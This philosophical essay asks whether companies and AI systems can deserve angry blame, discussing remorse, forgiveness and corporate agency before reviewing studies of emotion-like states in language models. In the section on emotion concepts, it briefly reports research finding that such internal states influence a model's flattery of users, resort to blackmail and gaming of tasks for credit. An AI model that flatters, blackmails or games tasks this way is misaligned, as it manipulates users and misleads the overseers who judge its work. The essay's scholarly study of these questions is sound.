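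He thinks this illustrates a paradox. It seems clear that a company like BP can be to blame for what it does, and also that there is something wrong with being angry at it. (BP later pleaded guilty to manslaughter and has paid more than $42 billion in criminal and civil penalties, but Shoemaker is asking about the sort of blame that passes between one person and another.)

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies can be blameworthy. Suppose a drilling company's policy is to skip an expensive safety test only if the well is stable, the crew is experienced enough, and the backup valve is reliable. Its three directors disagree about which of these conditions are met.

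| | Is the well stable? | Is the crew experienced enough? | Is the valve reliable? | Should we skip the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on whether to skip the test, the company will run it, although it has officially accepted three claims that together imply it should skip the test. A company that often contradicted itself like this would be hard to deal with and would soon lose credibility. Pettit argues that companies are therefore under great pressure to vote on the separate questions and accept whatever follows. This company will then skip the test, even though every director thinks the company should run it.

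The decision seems to be the company's own. Pettit adds that a company can be free in the sense that matters for responsibility, because it can exchange reasons with others and act on those it accepts. So if the well explodes, the company looks blameworthy. Yet it is hard to be angry with any of the directors, particularly if the three votes took place months apart and nobody noticed their combined effect. Shoemaker calls this a pure case. He suspects that when people are angry with a real company, they often have its chief executive in mind, and a pure case has no such target.

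### What forgiveness waits for

Björnsson and Hess would say that the drilling company can be a fitting target of anger if it is capable of the equivalent of guilt. Shoemaker accepts that a company can have the equivalent of guilt, and even of regret, which he thinks is mainly a matter of changing how one makes decisions. But he argues that it can't have remorse.

Shoemaker tries to work out the aim of anger by looking at what ends it. Suppose you promise to help a friend move house and don't turn up. She is furious. You might admit your fault, apologise, pay for a removal van, or resolve to keep your promises in future. Each of these makes her more likely to forgive you, but according to the psychological research Shoemaker cites, sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else. He thinks the other responses matter mostly as signs of remorse. If she found out that you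 had apologised without feeling any, she would probably take her forgiveness back.

The psychological surveys that Shoemaker quotes describe remorse as being truly sorry for what one did and now knowing how the other person feels. He says that guilt makes a wrongdoer want to repair the damage, while remorse makes him go over what he did again and again. Remorse hurts because he now sees the event as his victim did and feels something of what she felt.

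Shoemaker thinks functional equivalents leave out the pained recognition of what one did from the victim's perspective. A company can go over the damage in review meetings without this recognition. He calls it "a purely phenomenological component" of accountability, and says that its importance doesn't lie in motivating the wrongdoer or teaching him anything. Pain alone isn't enough, since a man who is miserable because he got caught still lacks this recognition. Companies also lack empathy, but Shoemaker doesn't offer it as an alternative to feeling. He means the ability to feel what someone else felt, so an agent that only worked out how the victim must see things would not have it.

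The argument is that people who blame angrily are demanding this recognition, and that it makes no sense to demand it of an agent that could never give it. On this view, companies can never give it, so they aren't fitting targets of angry blame.

The research on forgiveness supports only part of this. It studies how people react to the remorse they perceive in other humans, who usually lack concern when they lack remorse, so we can't tell from it how much forgiveness depends on the feeling and how much on the concern. People's reasons for letting go of anger may also differ from what justified the anger in the first place. A landlord may forgive a tenant's debt because she has had a terrible year, though that isn't why she owed him the rent.

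Forgiveness may not require remorse. Strawson thought that asking for forgiveness involves acknowledging that others could properly resent the attitude behind one's action, and repudiating that attitude for the future. A company could apparently do both. Shoemaker would say that a repudiation is only an action, and that an angry person wants to know what lies behind it.

### Protest without anger

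Some philosophers would dissolve the paradox by denying that blame needs a response from its target. Shoemaker discusses the case of an enslaved man in the seventeenth century who angrily blames the slaveholder. The slaveholder is only amused, because he can't see the man's interests as giving him any reason to act. Yet the man's blame seems perfectly appropriate. On the view that blame is protest, it is appropriate because he is standing up for himself and rejecting the claim that others may treat him this way. People can protest against a company too, and the company can respond by changing its behaviour.

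Shoemaker objects that protest and blame often occur separately. When Sister Helen Prejean holds a candlelit vigil outside a prison before an execution, she protests without blaming anyone. We also sometimes blame people we love for a moment of weakness, though they have never doubted that we matter, so there is nothing to protest. Shoemaker then asks us to imagine that the enslaved man's anger shocks the slaveholder into seeing, with horror, what he has done. We would find that outcome much more satisfying, which suggests to Shoemaker that it is the fullest aim of blame.

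Anger is more satisfying when it achieves its fullest aim, but it can be fitting even when it doesn't, as it was when the slaveholder laughed. Shoemaker could answer that the slaveholder at least had the potential to be horrified. That potential would have to be very distant, since by stipulation he can't currently take the man's interests seriously.

Shoemaker's own solution is that there are several kinds of blame because there are several kinds of responsibility. Companies can weigh reasons and change their policies, so they are answerable, and we can properly disapprove of them and protest against what they do. But he thinks accountability requires an emotional regard for others, which companies lack. On this view, BP was answerable but not accountable, so people in New Orleans were right to protest but had no proper target for their rage.

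This removes the contradiction, but much depends on how strictly we can separate disapproval from anger. The widow of one of the rig workers might accept that no manager was particularly at fault. Shoemaker's view implies that she may disapprove of BP's judgement, as a shareholder might, and campaign against the company, but that she may not resent it for putting her husband's life below its schedule. Yet that ranking seems to be exactly what she would hold against BP.

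### A sincere apology from BP

In his article, Shoemaker reports an objection from Björnsson. Suppose you write BP an angry letter, and its reply shows that it understands why you are outraged. BP has brought in independent experts, admits that it gave too little weight to safety and wildlife, and is doing everything reasonable to repair the damage. It holds regular meetings to consider what it should have done differently. You also conclude that it isn't doing this just to get rid of you. You might well stop being angry, and it is unclear what a feeling of remorse would add.

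Shoemaker replies that all of these are decisions and actions, which in human beings are merely signs of what an angry person really wants. He thinks feeling matters because it determines whether an apology is sincere. If we doubted a person's apology, there would be a fact to discover about their sincerity, however well hidden. BP has no emotions that could make its apology sincere or insincere, so in his view there is nothing more to find out.

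But there is often more to find out about a company. An investigator might find minutes showing that BP planned to disband the review as soon as newspapers lost interest, or learn that it had ordered similar reviews after accidents that never became public. Either discovery would bear on whether BP's reply to you was sincere, even though it wouldn't concern what anything felt like. Rozeboom defines a company as sincere if the values it means to express also guide what it does, and there can be facts about this that no outsider has seen.

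Shoemaker's reply also values remorse for its function. He had argued that the importance of remorse doesn't come from what it does, but if remorse matters because it makes an apology sincere, something else might do that instead. He acknowledges this and concedes that sincerity may be what blame demands, and remorse only the human way of showing it. He draws on the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions are commitment devices. Because remorse is painful and hard to fake, it shows other people that someone will stick to shared values even when doing so requires sacrifice.

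A company could install another kind of commitment device, one that triggers a response automatically whenever the company does wrong, regardless of its short-term profits. Shoemaker compares this to a Cold War doomsday device, and says the cost must be too high for the company to treat as an ordinary business expense. The drilling company might write into its constitution that if it kills anyone by skipping a test, it will stop all drilling for three months and open its records to the victim's family. Shoemaker accepts that a company with a strong enough device could have a functional equivalent of remorse and belong, at least to some extent, to the community of accountable agents. He thinks no existing company does nearly enough.

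This changes what he and Björnsson and Hess disagree about. If an unfeeling device can make a company accountable, accountability doesn't require felt experience, and the remaining dispute is mostly about how demanding the equivalent must be and whether real companies have it.

The device might still be too crude. A husband could arrange for a florist to deliver an extravagant bouquet whenever he forgot his wedding anniversary. The arrangement would bind him and cost him money, but his wife might feel that he was paying to avoid thinking about her. Likewise, the drilling company would have to respond to this family and what it had lost, which an automatic penalty doesn't do.

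### Answering a moral demand

Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) offers an account of what the family would want beyond the penalty. Morrison and colleagues illustrate it with John, who behaves towards Jane in a way she experiences as harassment. When she tells him so, he might treat her complaint as information and stop because he thinks harassment is bad in general. But he might also recognise that Jane is entitled to demand that he stop, so that her demand gives him a new reason to do so. Darwall thinks moral agents have this kind of authority over one another, and that being accountable involves being able to recognise it.

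Morrison and colleagues turn this into three conditions that a company must meet. First, others must be able to form attitudes such as resentment towards it. Second, they must be able to start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes. People can speak to John directly, but they can address a company only through a forum such as a complaints office, a court or social media. Everyone the company affects must have access to at least one such forum, if only through a representative, and what they say must reach the people who make its decisions. A company that employs someone to read angry messages, but doesn't require him to pass them on, isn't letting people talk to it.

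The third condition is the most important. The company must be able to acknowledge other people's authority, which involves three abilities:

1. It can give weight to a complaint because of who is making it, and not just because the complaint might damage sales.
2. It can look at its own conduct independently of its existing beliefs and aims, as another party would.
3. It can respond appropriately, by justifying what it did or else by admitting fault, making amends and binding itself to change.

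They cite Coca-Cola as an example of an apparent admission of fault. In 2015 its chief executive responded to criticism of the company's approach to obesity research by acknowledging fault and promising more openness. They don't claim that Coca-Cola or any other company meets all three conditions.

None of these abilities is defined by how it feels. A company might conclude that a person who had done what it did ought to feel guilty, and act accordingly, without feeling guilty itself. Morrison and colleagues reply to Shoemaker that we can't be certain of other people's sincerity either. The most we can hope for is a credible sign, and companies can give those. This doesn't quite answer his claim that a company's sign has no fact about its sincerity to reveal. Their own account supplies a better answer, since whether a company gives weight to complaints for their own sake is a fact about how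 it makes decisions.

Their imaginary charity, ImpactCo, shows what the third condition adds to intelligence and self-control. ImpactCo runs excellent schools in poor countries. When it learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils, it weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose in a scandal, and covers up the crime. Its culture is so focused on survival that the charity can consider the children only as a threat to its mission. Morrison and colleagues conclude that ImpactCo isn't a moral agent.

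That conclusion is uncomfortable because most people would think ImpactCo was very much to blame. An account that lets a company escape blame by becoming unable to listen to its victims has something wrong with it. The authors add that a change of policy could give ImpactCo the missing ability, which suggests a repair. If ImpactCo can learn to listen and chooses not to, it is reasonable to count it as accountable. The repaired account keeps its main advantage, which is that it explains, without mentioning feelings, what ImpactCo's victims should be able to demand of it.

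### Sepinwall's case against blaming companies

Amy Sepinwall thinks this leaves out what blame is for. In *The Unemotional Corporation* (2014), she gives two reasons why an agent needs emotions. First, it must imagine how its actions would feel to others in order to know right from wrong, which is close to Véliz's argument. Second, blame seems to require a target that can feel bad. When we blame someone, we give her a sinking feeling in the stomach and an internal cringe, and Sepinwall suspects that causing these feelings may be a significant part of the point of blame.

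In a later chapter on shared responsibility for corporate wrongdoing, Sepinwall argues that even if a company is a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, it isn't blameworthy in its own right because it can't experience guilt. On this view, we should blame the senior managers instead. Courts may still penalise the company, either to deter it or, as Sepinwall suggested to Corporate Crime Reporter, to punish the managers indirectly by damaging their project.

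The advice about managers is sensible whenever managers are at fault, but it doesn't help with the drilling company, where every director wanted to run the test. If the well exploded, Sepinwall's view would leave nobody to blame for the decision. That might be true, but it counts against the view, and the argument for accepting that conclusion is that blame is meant to make its target feel bad.

Morrison and colleagues reply with Strawson's point that the usefulness of resentment doesn't make it fitting. Sepinwall's argument therefore works only if the wish to cause pain is part of resentment itself. McKenna, who also doubts that companies can be fitting targets of blame, thinks it isn't. In his view, when we blame someone we are trying to get an answer, though we know that our blame may hurt, much as a doctor knows that an injection will.

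### A condition or a hope

Miranda Fricker agrees with Shoemaker about the aim of angry blame. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), she imagines neighbours who promise to walk your dog while you are away and then don't bother. When you tell them, with feeling, that they have let you down, the point is to make them feel remorse, so that they see what they did more as you see it. Sometimes they don't yet accept that they had a reason to act differently. Blaming them as if they already accepted this may lead them to accept it, provided that they want your respect.

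But Fricker argues that a feature can be central to explaining blame without being present in every case. We sometimes blame the managers of a distant company for a strike without feeling anything. We blame some people silently because we know they will never understand. We also blame schools and governments. Fricker explains these cases as developments of face-to-face blame that keep part of its purpose. When I tell a friend that I blame the managers for the strike, for instance, I am trying to bring my friend's moral view closer to mine.

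Fricker shows that even if anger aims at remorse, we need a separate argument to conclude that only agents capable of remorse deserve anger. This doesn't show that an agent incapable of remorse can be accountable. Shoemaker already allows us to make cool judgements about companies, and most people who will never understand what they did could in principle have understood it.

When people hope for remorse from each other, they very often don't get it. Some people wait for years for a father to see what he did to them, and he dies still thinking he was strict but fair. Nobody concludes from this that he wasn't accountable. A defender of Shoemaker will say that the father could have felt remorse, so the hard case is someone who couldn't.

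The man who forgot to drive his neighbour to hospital may be such a person. He has trained himself to consider other people's needs, but he can't feel what they feel. His neighbour is angry that he didn't come, and she also wants him to know what it was like to sit by the window with her coat on for two hours. He could have come, even though he can't know what the wait was like for her. She wants him to know this only because he didn't come, and it would be strange if his inability to know it made her anger at his absence unjustified.

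Shoemaker can reply that both demands depend on the same capacity. On this view, if the man can't feel what his neighbour feels, he could never have shown her proper regard, even by turning up on time. But then the argument from forgiveness gives no new reason to think that accountability requires feeling, because it depends on the claim that regard requires emotional empathy. His case gives reason to doubt that claim, since his neighbour seems to matter in his decisions for her own sake.

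So the wish that a wrongdoer should feel something looks more like a serious hope than a condition of accountability. Someone who learns that this hope can never come true has still lost something. The neighbour may decide that she can rely on the man but can't be close to him. If full accountability means being open to every reaction people can have to one another, he may fall a little short of it. But he can still be forgiven, because people sometimes forgive wrongdoers who have died or never repented, and he has at least admitted his fault and changed.

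Sometimes a company may be the only party left that can admit the fault. In July 2015, according to LeBar, Mitsubishi executives apologised to James Murphy for how the company had treated him as a prisoner of war in its copper mines during the Second World War. After seventy years, the executives had presumably not run the mines themselves. They could be ashamed of their company and sorry for Murphy, but they couldn't feel remorse in Shoemaker's sense for something they hadn't done. If only an agent capable of remorse could be accountable to Murphy, then he had no reason to forgive the company, and the executives who apologised for it had not wronged him.

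## Companies with feeling members and machines with none

*Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* (LeBar, 2019) compares two apologies to prisoners of war. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered a "heartfelt apology" to many people, including the prisoners, and many of the former prisoners, Murphy among them, turned their backs and left the room. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy in private, apologised for depriving the prisoners of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, and bowed to him. One of them, Hikari Kimura, spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Murphy said after the meeting that he had not expected the executives to put so much feeling into their apology.

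As LeBar points out, that pained sense belonged to the people in the room. This is awkward for anyone who accepts two widely held views about corporate agency. One is that a company is a full member of the moral community in its own right, whatever its members are like. The other is that membership requires an ability to engage with others through the full range of reactive attitudes. If Mitsubishi needed its executives' feelings to engage with Murphy, it doesn't seem to have had that ability in its own right. LeBar offers no worked-out solution. (The nearest model he finds is French's idea of agents who take on someone else's interests as their own, as parents do with their children's.)

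The two apologies differed in more than feeling, though. The ambassador spoke for a government and addressed almost everyone who had suffered in the war. The executives spoke for the company that had run the mine, and they apologized to a man who had worked there for what the company had done to him. So a letter with the same content but no bow might also have satisfied Murphy.

The Acme case shows why companies are imperfect evidence that accountability doesn't require feeling. Acme could apologise without anyone there feeling guilty, but somebody had to notice what was happening to the river. An inspector might report foam on the water because the thought of children swimming there sickens her, and the company then acts on her report. Björnsson and Hess count it as a strength of companies that they can draw on whatever their members notice and understand. But because Acme draws on members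 who feel, it can't show that the capacities involved in caring would survive if nobody in it felt anything. Similarly, a man who can't read may run a successful shop because his wife reads him the post, but his success doesn't show that the shop could manage if neither of them could read.

### Guilt felt on a company's behalf

In *I, Volkswagen*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins (2022) treats a company's members as essential to its blameworthiness. Philosophers who defend corporate blame tend to treat companies as something like complicated robots, with states that function like beliefs and desires. Collins finds this puzzling, because people don't blame robots. If a robot's functional states don't make it blameworthy, a company's shouldn't either, unless the company has something the robot lacks.

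Collins's answer is a capacity for "moral self-awareness", which Collins analyses in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023). An agent with this capacity has the concept of wrongness and can apply it to itself. It can also be aware that it has done wrong, is doing wrong or is about to, and this awareness involves experience. Collins describes it as a kind of grasping, feeling or acquaintance.

To apply the concept of wrongness to itself, a robot must register that it is the one acting. It might register that the robot on the table is about to do wrong without registering that it is that robot, much as a patient may hear a nurse asking about bed nine without realising that she is in bed nine. Once the robot has made the connection, it can stop itself or say sorry. Collins thinks present-day machines can make this connection. They can also have the concept of wrongness, since a machine can label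 certain constraints as what morality requires, but they lack the awareness.

Companies can have it, on Collins's view, because their members can feel guilty as members. Suppose a hospital sends a patient home too early while the nurse in charge of the ward is on holiday. She did nothing wrong herself, but she may still feel guilty as part of the hospital and think, "We should never have let him go." Collins holds that when members feel guilt in this way, the organisation literally feels it. Mitsubishi's executives would then have brought the company's own shame into the room, and LeBar's two propositions would no longer conflict. (Kimura's words "as a fellow human being" suggest that he was also speaking for himself.)

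A company probably doesn't feel guilt just because its members do. When a striker scores, the rules of football count the goal as his team's, but his knee injury is not the team's injury. A company's constitution can similarly count the board's vote as the company's decision, but no constitution seems able to make the company feel what its members feel.

Collins's view that people don't blame robots because robots have no experience is also open to question, since people may instead be responding to other things that simple robots lack. A machine that attaches the label "wrong" to a list of forbidden actions has a much thinner concept of wrongness than Semler requires. It also lacks the capacities that Björnsson and Hess associate with caring, because it detects nothing that isn't on the list and doesn't change its priorities after failing.

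We can't use real companies to decide between the two accounts. Collins requires only the capacity for moral self-awareness, so Acme would pass even if its employees never felt guilty, provided that they could. The accounts would differ if Acme gradually replaced its staff with software that did the same jobs equally well. On Björnsson and Hess's account, Acme would remain just as accountable. On Collins's, it would stop being blameworthy when the last employee retired, even if it then made the same decision about the river for the same reasons. That result is strange, although someone who is already certain that robots can't be to blame may accept it.

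The account also makes it harder to deny groups moral rights, as Collins acknowledges in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*. Philosophers commonly hold that groups can be blameworthy but, because they aren't sentient, have no moral rights. That reason is weaker if a group is blameworthy only because it acquires something like sentience from its members.

### Leffler's zombie companies

In 2018 Hess argued that a company can be a moral agent without felt experience, even by Immanuel Kant's demanding standard. A Kantian moral agent acts on principles and can ask whether it could accept everyone else acting on them too. A company might do this through an office that reviews each plan and rejects any that would work only if other companies didn't copy it, such as dumping waste in a river they all need clean.

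Hess also replied to an old objection to treating companies as moral agents. The objection is that moral agents must be persons, and persons are entitled to significant rights and protections, which it would be absurd to give companies. Hess answers that something can be a moral agent without being a person. Olof Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated*, thinks the objection doesn't depend on personhood, so he argues directly from the concern we owe to human beings but not to companies.

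However, Leffler doesn't want people to stop blaming companies. He distinguishes beings that are "respectable", as humans are, from beings that are merely "notable", which others may treat however best serves their own interests. Companies are at best notable because they experience nothing. But treating them as responsible can help them do better and become more sophisticated, so people have a practical reason to keep doing so, partly as a kind of bluff.

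A rig worker's widow who resents BP isn't bluffing or trying to make BP more sophisticated. Leffler's proposal is therefore open to Strawson's complaint about justifying blame by its usefulness. The proposal may be the best anyone can do if companies aren't accountable, but it gives no further reason to think they aren't.

### From people to machines

An artificial agent, unlike a company, has no members who can feel. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List explores how far the theory of group agents still applies to it. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on both. Companies and some computer systems fit this definition, and List suggests that a company could even count as a special case of artificial intelligence. He tentatively concludes that artificial systems could be responsible moral agents under certain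 conditions. He also thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to be moral agents or someone else has accepted liability for what they do.

The same comparison can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä adapt arguments about groups to argue that a robot wouldn't be responsible even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history, and they think a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy. This objection doesn't depend on whether the robot has feelings, because a robot that felt guilt would have the same history.

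Comparing machines with companies is also a poor way to show that responsibility doesn't require feeling, for the reason that Acme was. A more popular argument starts with individual human beings instead. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, calls it the Extension Argument and finds it in the work of Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage. It runs roughly as follows:

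1. Highly developed unconscious machines and adult human beings don't differ in any underlying way that matters to moral responsibility.
2. If they don't, we should decide whether to attribute responsibility to either of them by the overall results of doing so.
3. Attributing responsibility to unconscious machines might turn out to have good results overall.
4. If attributing responsibility to a kind of being has good results overall, beings of that kind are responsible.
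5. So unconscious machines might turn out to be responsible.

Hage defends the first premise by arguing that science can explain what people do by physical causes alone. If so, felt experience itself has no effect on behaviour, and Hage doubts that something with no effects could make humans responsible. The second premise draws most on Dennett, who thinks that holding people responsible, even somewhat arbitrarily, makes them take fewer risks with their own characters. He sees no reason to care whether they are responsible in some deeper sense that makes no difference to society.

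Bernáth objects that the grounds for these premises conflict. Accepting the first premise means giving up, on scientific grounds, the widely shared moral conviction that experience matters to responsibility. But the second and fourth premises are also moral convictions, and they are more controversial than that one and have no scientific support. A defender could reply that moral convictions are reliable unless scientific evidence defeats them, and that it has defeated only the one about experience. This reply requires very solid evidence, and Bernáth points out that serious philosophers still dispute whether the science shows that experience has no effects.

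The fourth premise seems to me the weakest. A referee might find that booking the captain whenever anybody swears keeps both teams quiet, but that wouldn't mean the captain had sworn. Whether someone is to blame depends on what they did, not on the later benefits of blaming them.

Bernáth's critique therefore succeeds against the Extension Argument, but Björnsson and Hess don't use that argument. They don't claim that experience has no effects, or that useful blame is always fitting. By their reasoning, a machine could be accountable only if it had the capacities that accountability requires. Two of Bernáth's objections would apply to them as well. One is that blame aims to make its target feel guilt or shame, and the other is that a robot could follow the rules of good care without understanding why they are good. These are close to the arguments of Carlsson and Véliz, and the same replies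 are available.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Whether any existing machine has the capacities involved in caring is partly an empirical question. The most relevant machines are large language models, which learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing and are then trained further to act as assistants. They use emotional language fluently. A model that has deleted the wrong file may produce an apology, but it learned from text full of people's apologies, so this is almost no evidence about whether it cares. An internal state that affected what the model did would be more significant, and a lasting concern would be more significant still.

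In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They work at Anthropic, which made the model. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character with that emotion. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. They call this pattern an emotion vector. They could then measure how active it was when the model processed other text.

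The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because he has taken some Tylenol and his pain has gone, and he asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when he said he had taken 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than when he said 1,000, though the rest of the message was the same. In another test, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became more active just before the model replied.

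The researchers tested whether the vectors affect anything by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They rated each activity from its choices, much as chess players are rated from their games. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then strengthened one vector at a time while the model processed half of the activities. The table shows the results for two of the vectors.

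| Vector | Correlation with an activity's original rating | Average change in rating after strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Blissful | 0.71 | +212 |
| Hostile | −0.74 | −303 |

On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77 per cent of its contests against a rival it had previously matched, and one that lost 303 points would win about 15 per cent. The researchers strengthened 35 vectors, and those that had correlated most closely with the model's preferences also changed those preferences most. They report that the vectors also influence the model's misbehaviour, including how often it flatters users, resorts to blackmail, or games a task to get credit for it.

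Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave as a person with the emotion might. They stress that this doesn't imply that it feels anything, and their experiments leave open whether it does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) asks what it would take for such states to serve the same functions as human emotions. This standard is higher because a state could make a model act like a frightened person without doing for the model what fear does for an animal in danger.

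One reason for doubt is that the researchers derived the vectors from stories about other characters. They compare the model to an author, and a novelist can use her understanding of grief to decide what a widow says next without grieving herself. But a novelist's characters don't usually act in the real world. If a bank carried out every instruction they gave, a desperate character could empty real accounts, and the customers would lose their money even if the author had been calm.

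The Tylenol test is good evidence that the model can meet something like the first of Björnsson and Hess's conditions on caring. It registered a danger that the user hadn't mentioned and didn't seem to have noticed. The second condition, that the agent respond non-strategically, is harder to assess. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the model calculates what it would gain by being helpful, but it may be responding to what a caring assistant would be likely to say, and only indirectly to the danger. Both explanations usually predict the same reply, so a good test would need a case in which the most caring-sounding reply was bad for the user.

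### Paying to punish unfairness

Giving something up is often better evidence of concern than kind words. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another player. An observer who has 10 points can spend up to 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. Punishing him brings the observer no material benefit, so an observer who does it seems to be reacting to the unfairness itself. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 artificial observers, created by giving personas to four language models. Each observer rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were after seeing the division and again after deciding whether to punish.

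The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division was 16 to 14 instead of equal, and stayed high however unfair it was. They were also less sensitive to the cost. In three of the four models, negative emotion predicted punishment more closely than in people. For example, the correlation between pleasant emotion and punishment was −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini and −0.19 for people. In a second experiment, asking observers to rate their emotions made both people and models more likely to punish.

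Liu and colleagues take this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. But the emotion they measured was a pair of numbers the model wrote. A model's output depends partly on what it has already written, so one that has just rated an unfair offer −80 may punish the divider only because punishment is consistent with that rating. The experiment shows that emotional language can change what a model does next, but not that an internal state resembling anger explains both the rating and the punishment. To test that, the researchers could have strengthened or weakened such a state directly, as the Anthropic team did.

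The models' willingness to punish regardless of how many points they lost is also hard to interpret. It isn't clear that losing points mattered to them, so their behavior may not show that they are more devoted to fairness than people are. One of them, GPT-3.5, was more likely to punish when it would lose more points by doing so. All four models are old, and newer ones might behave differently, but the same doubt would apply to any agent that had nothing to lose.

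### Concern that lasts

Caring is a lasting concern, but even an internal state that drives behaviour may last only a moment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is processing. They also looked for a more persistent state by training a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On their own test dialogues, it identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they doubted that it had found a real persistent state.

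The researchers suggest that the model may instead recover the emotion from earlier in the conversation when needed. This wouldn't rule out caring, since a woman with a very poor memory might keep up a friendship by rereading her diary every morning. It matters more whether anything carries over to the next conversation.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts the Anthropic results but argues that functional emotion of this kind falls short of character, a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. Zare thinks character requires three further conditions. The agent must have something at stake, meaning that some events threaten its ability to keep functioning. It must have a history that changes how it responds, not just a record it can consult. And it must have a model of itself that connects this history with persistent values. A language model can write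 a grateful message, for instance, but it generally doesn't acquire an obligation that persists because it remembers the favour.

Kovač and colleagues found that the values models expressed in different simulated situations became less stable as conversations grew longer. Chen and colleagues found that they could monitor and change a model's character traits using patterns in its activations. Zare cites both findings and concludes that a model's persona is more like an adjustable setting than a commitment that maintains itself.

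The first finding, that a model's apparent caring can fade over a long conversation, is more damaging. A long conversation is an ordinary pressure, and we would doubt a man's devotion to his daughter if it faded over dinner. Changing a model by altering its activations isn't very different from what happened to Phineas Gage. An iron rod changed his character, but nobody thinks this proves he never had one.

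Zare's conditions aren't equally relevant to accountability. Having something at stake explains how events could be good or bad for a machine. As Zare points out, a machine can ignore a sentence about a flat battery but not the flat battery itself. It is less obvious why a machine would need to fear for itself to be concerned about others. Zare admits that a machine that protects itself may be dangerous. An agent with no interest in its own survival might put others first more easily.

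History matters more, because Björnsson and Hess's third condition requires an agent to examine itself and adjust its priorities after failing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots would need "machine guilt", an internal state that leads them to revise their representations after a mistake so that they don't repeat it. Such a revision would resemble guilt only if it changed the robot's priorities, as it would need to if the robot had recognised a man as a farmer and shot him because he was in the way. A robot that shot him because it mistook his rake for a rifle would only need to get better at recognising objects.

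When a language model has treated a user badly, it may apologise and behave better for the rest of the conversation. But lasting corrections often come from the engineers who retrain it. Unlike the managers who changed Acme's priorities, who were part of Acme, these engineers aren't part of the model. We could count the model and its engineers together as one agent, like the hybrids of people and machines that Hakli and Mäkelä also consider. That agent might well be able to correct itself, but it would have members who feel.

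Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an artificial system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify a system's beliefs and desires by examining its activations, and proposes looking for lasting commitments from the outside. His test is whether the system changes its way of thinking when its own limitations change, so that it keeps pursuing the aim as well as it can. He calls this capacity meta-reflection. Checking whether the system obeys the norms isn't enough, because a committed agent sometimes makes mistakes and an uncommitted one may happen to conform.

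A woman committed to keeping her appointments will start writing them down if her memory begins to fail. Similarly, if a model committed to not harming people had less time to think, it would look for a quicker way to check for harm instead of skipping the check. Looking for this kind of adaptation is a promising test, because persisting in an aim despite difficulties is a large part of lasting concern. But a con artist with a failing memory will also start taking notes, so the test can't by itself distinguish a commitment to treating people well from a commitment to seeming to. Researchers would also have to include cases in which nobody could find out, such as a leak at Acme that no outsider could trace.

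On this evidence, present models can recognise much of what matters morally, but it is uncertain whether they are moved by it in the right way, and they are least convincing at correcting themselves permanently. If they aren't accountable, these shortcomings may be enough to explain why, whether or not they feel anything. Testing Björnsson and Hess's view requires an agent with all of these capacities and no feelings, so present models can't serve as a test case.

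### Where an unfeeling moral agent may not belong

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines that developers have built a machine that reasons well about morality and acts for moral reasons but has no conscious experience. One might think there could then be no reason to prefer that a human make any particular moral decision. If two human doctors are equally good, it doesn't matter which one decides, so preferring the human over the machine might seem to be mere prejudice in favour of our own species.

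Semler rejects this view. Unlike the artificial agent, a human agent can be wronged. A human agent also feels emotions, while the artificial agent would have at most a functional equivalent of them. Semler argues that even if humans don't make better moral decisions, these differences matter in relationships and in some forms of responsibility, so it would sometimes be wrong to leave a decision to the artificial agent.

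Suppose an old man is on life support and never told anyone what he would want. His daughter and an artificial agent that has studied his whole life both conclude that the doctors should let him die. It still seems right for the daughter to decide, because she loves him and will have to live with the decision.

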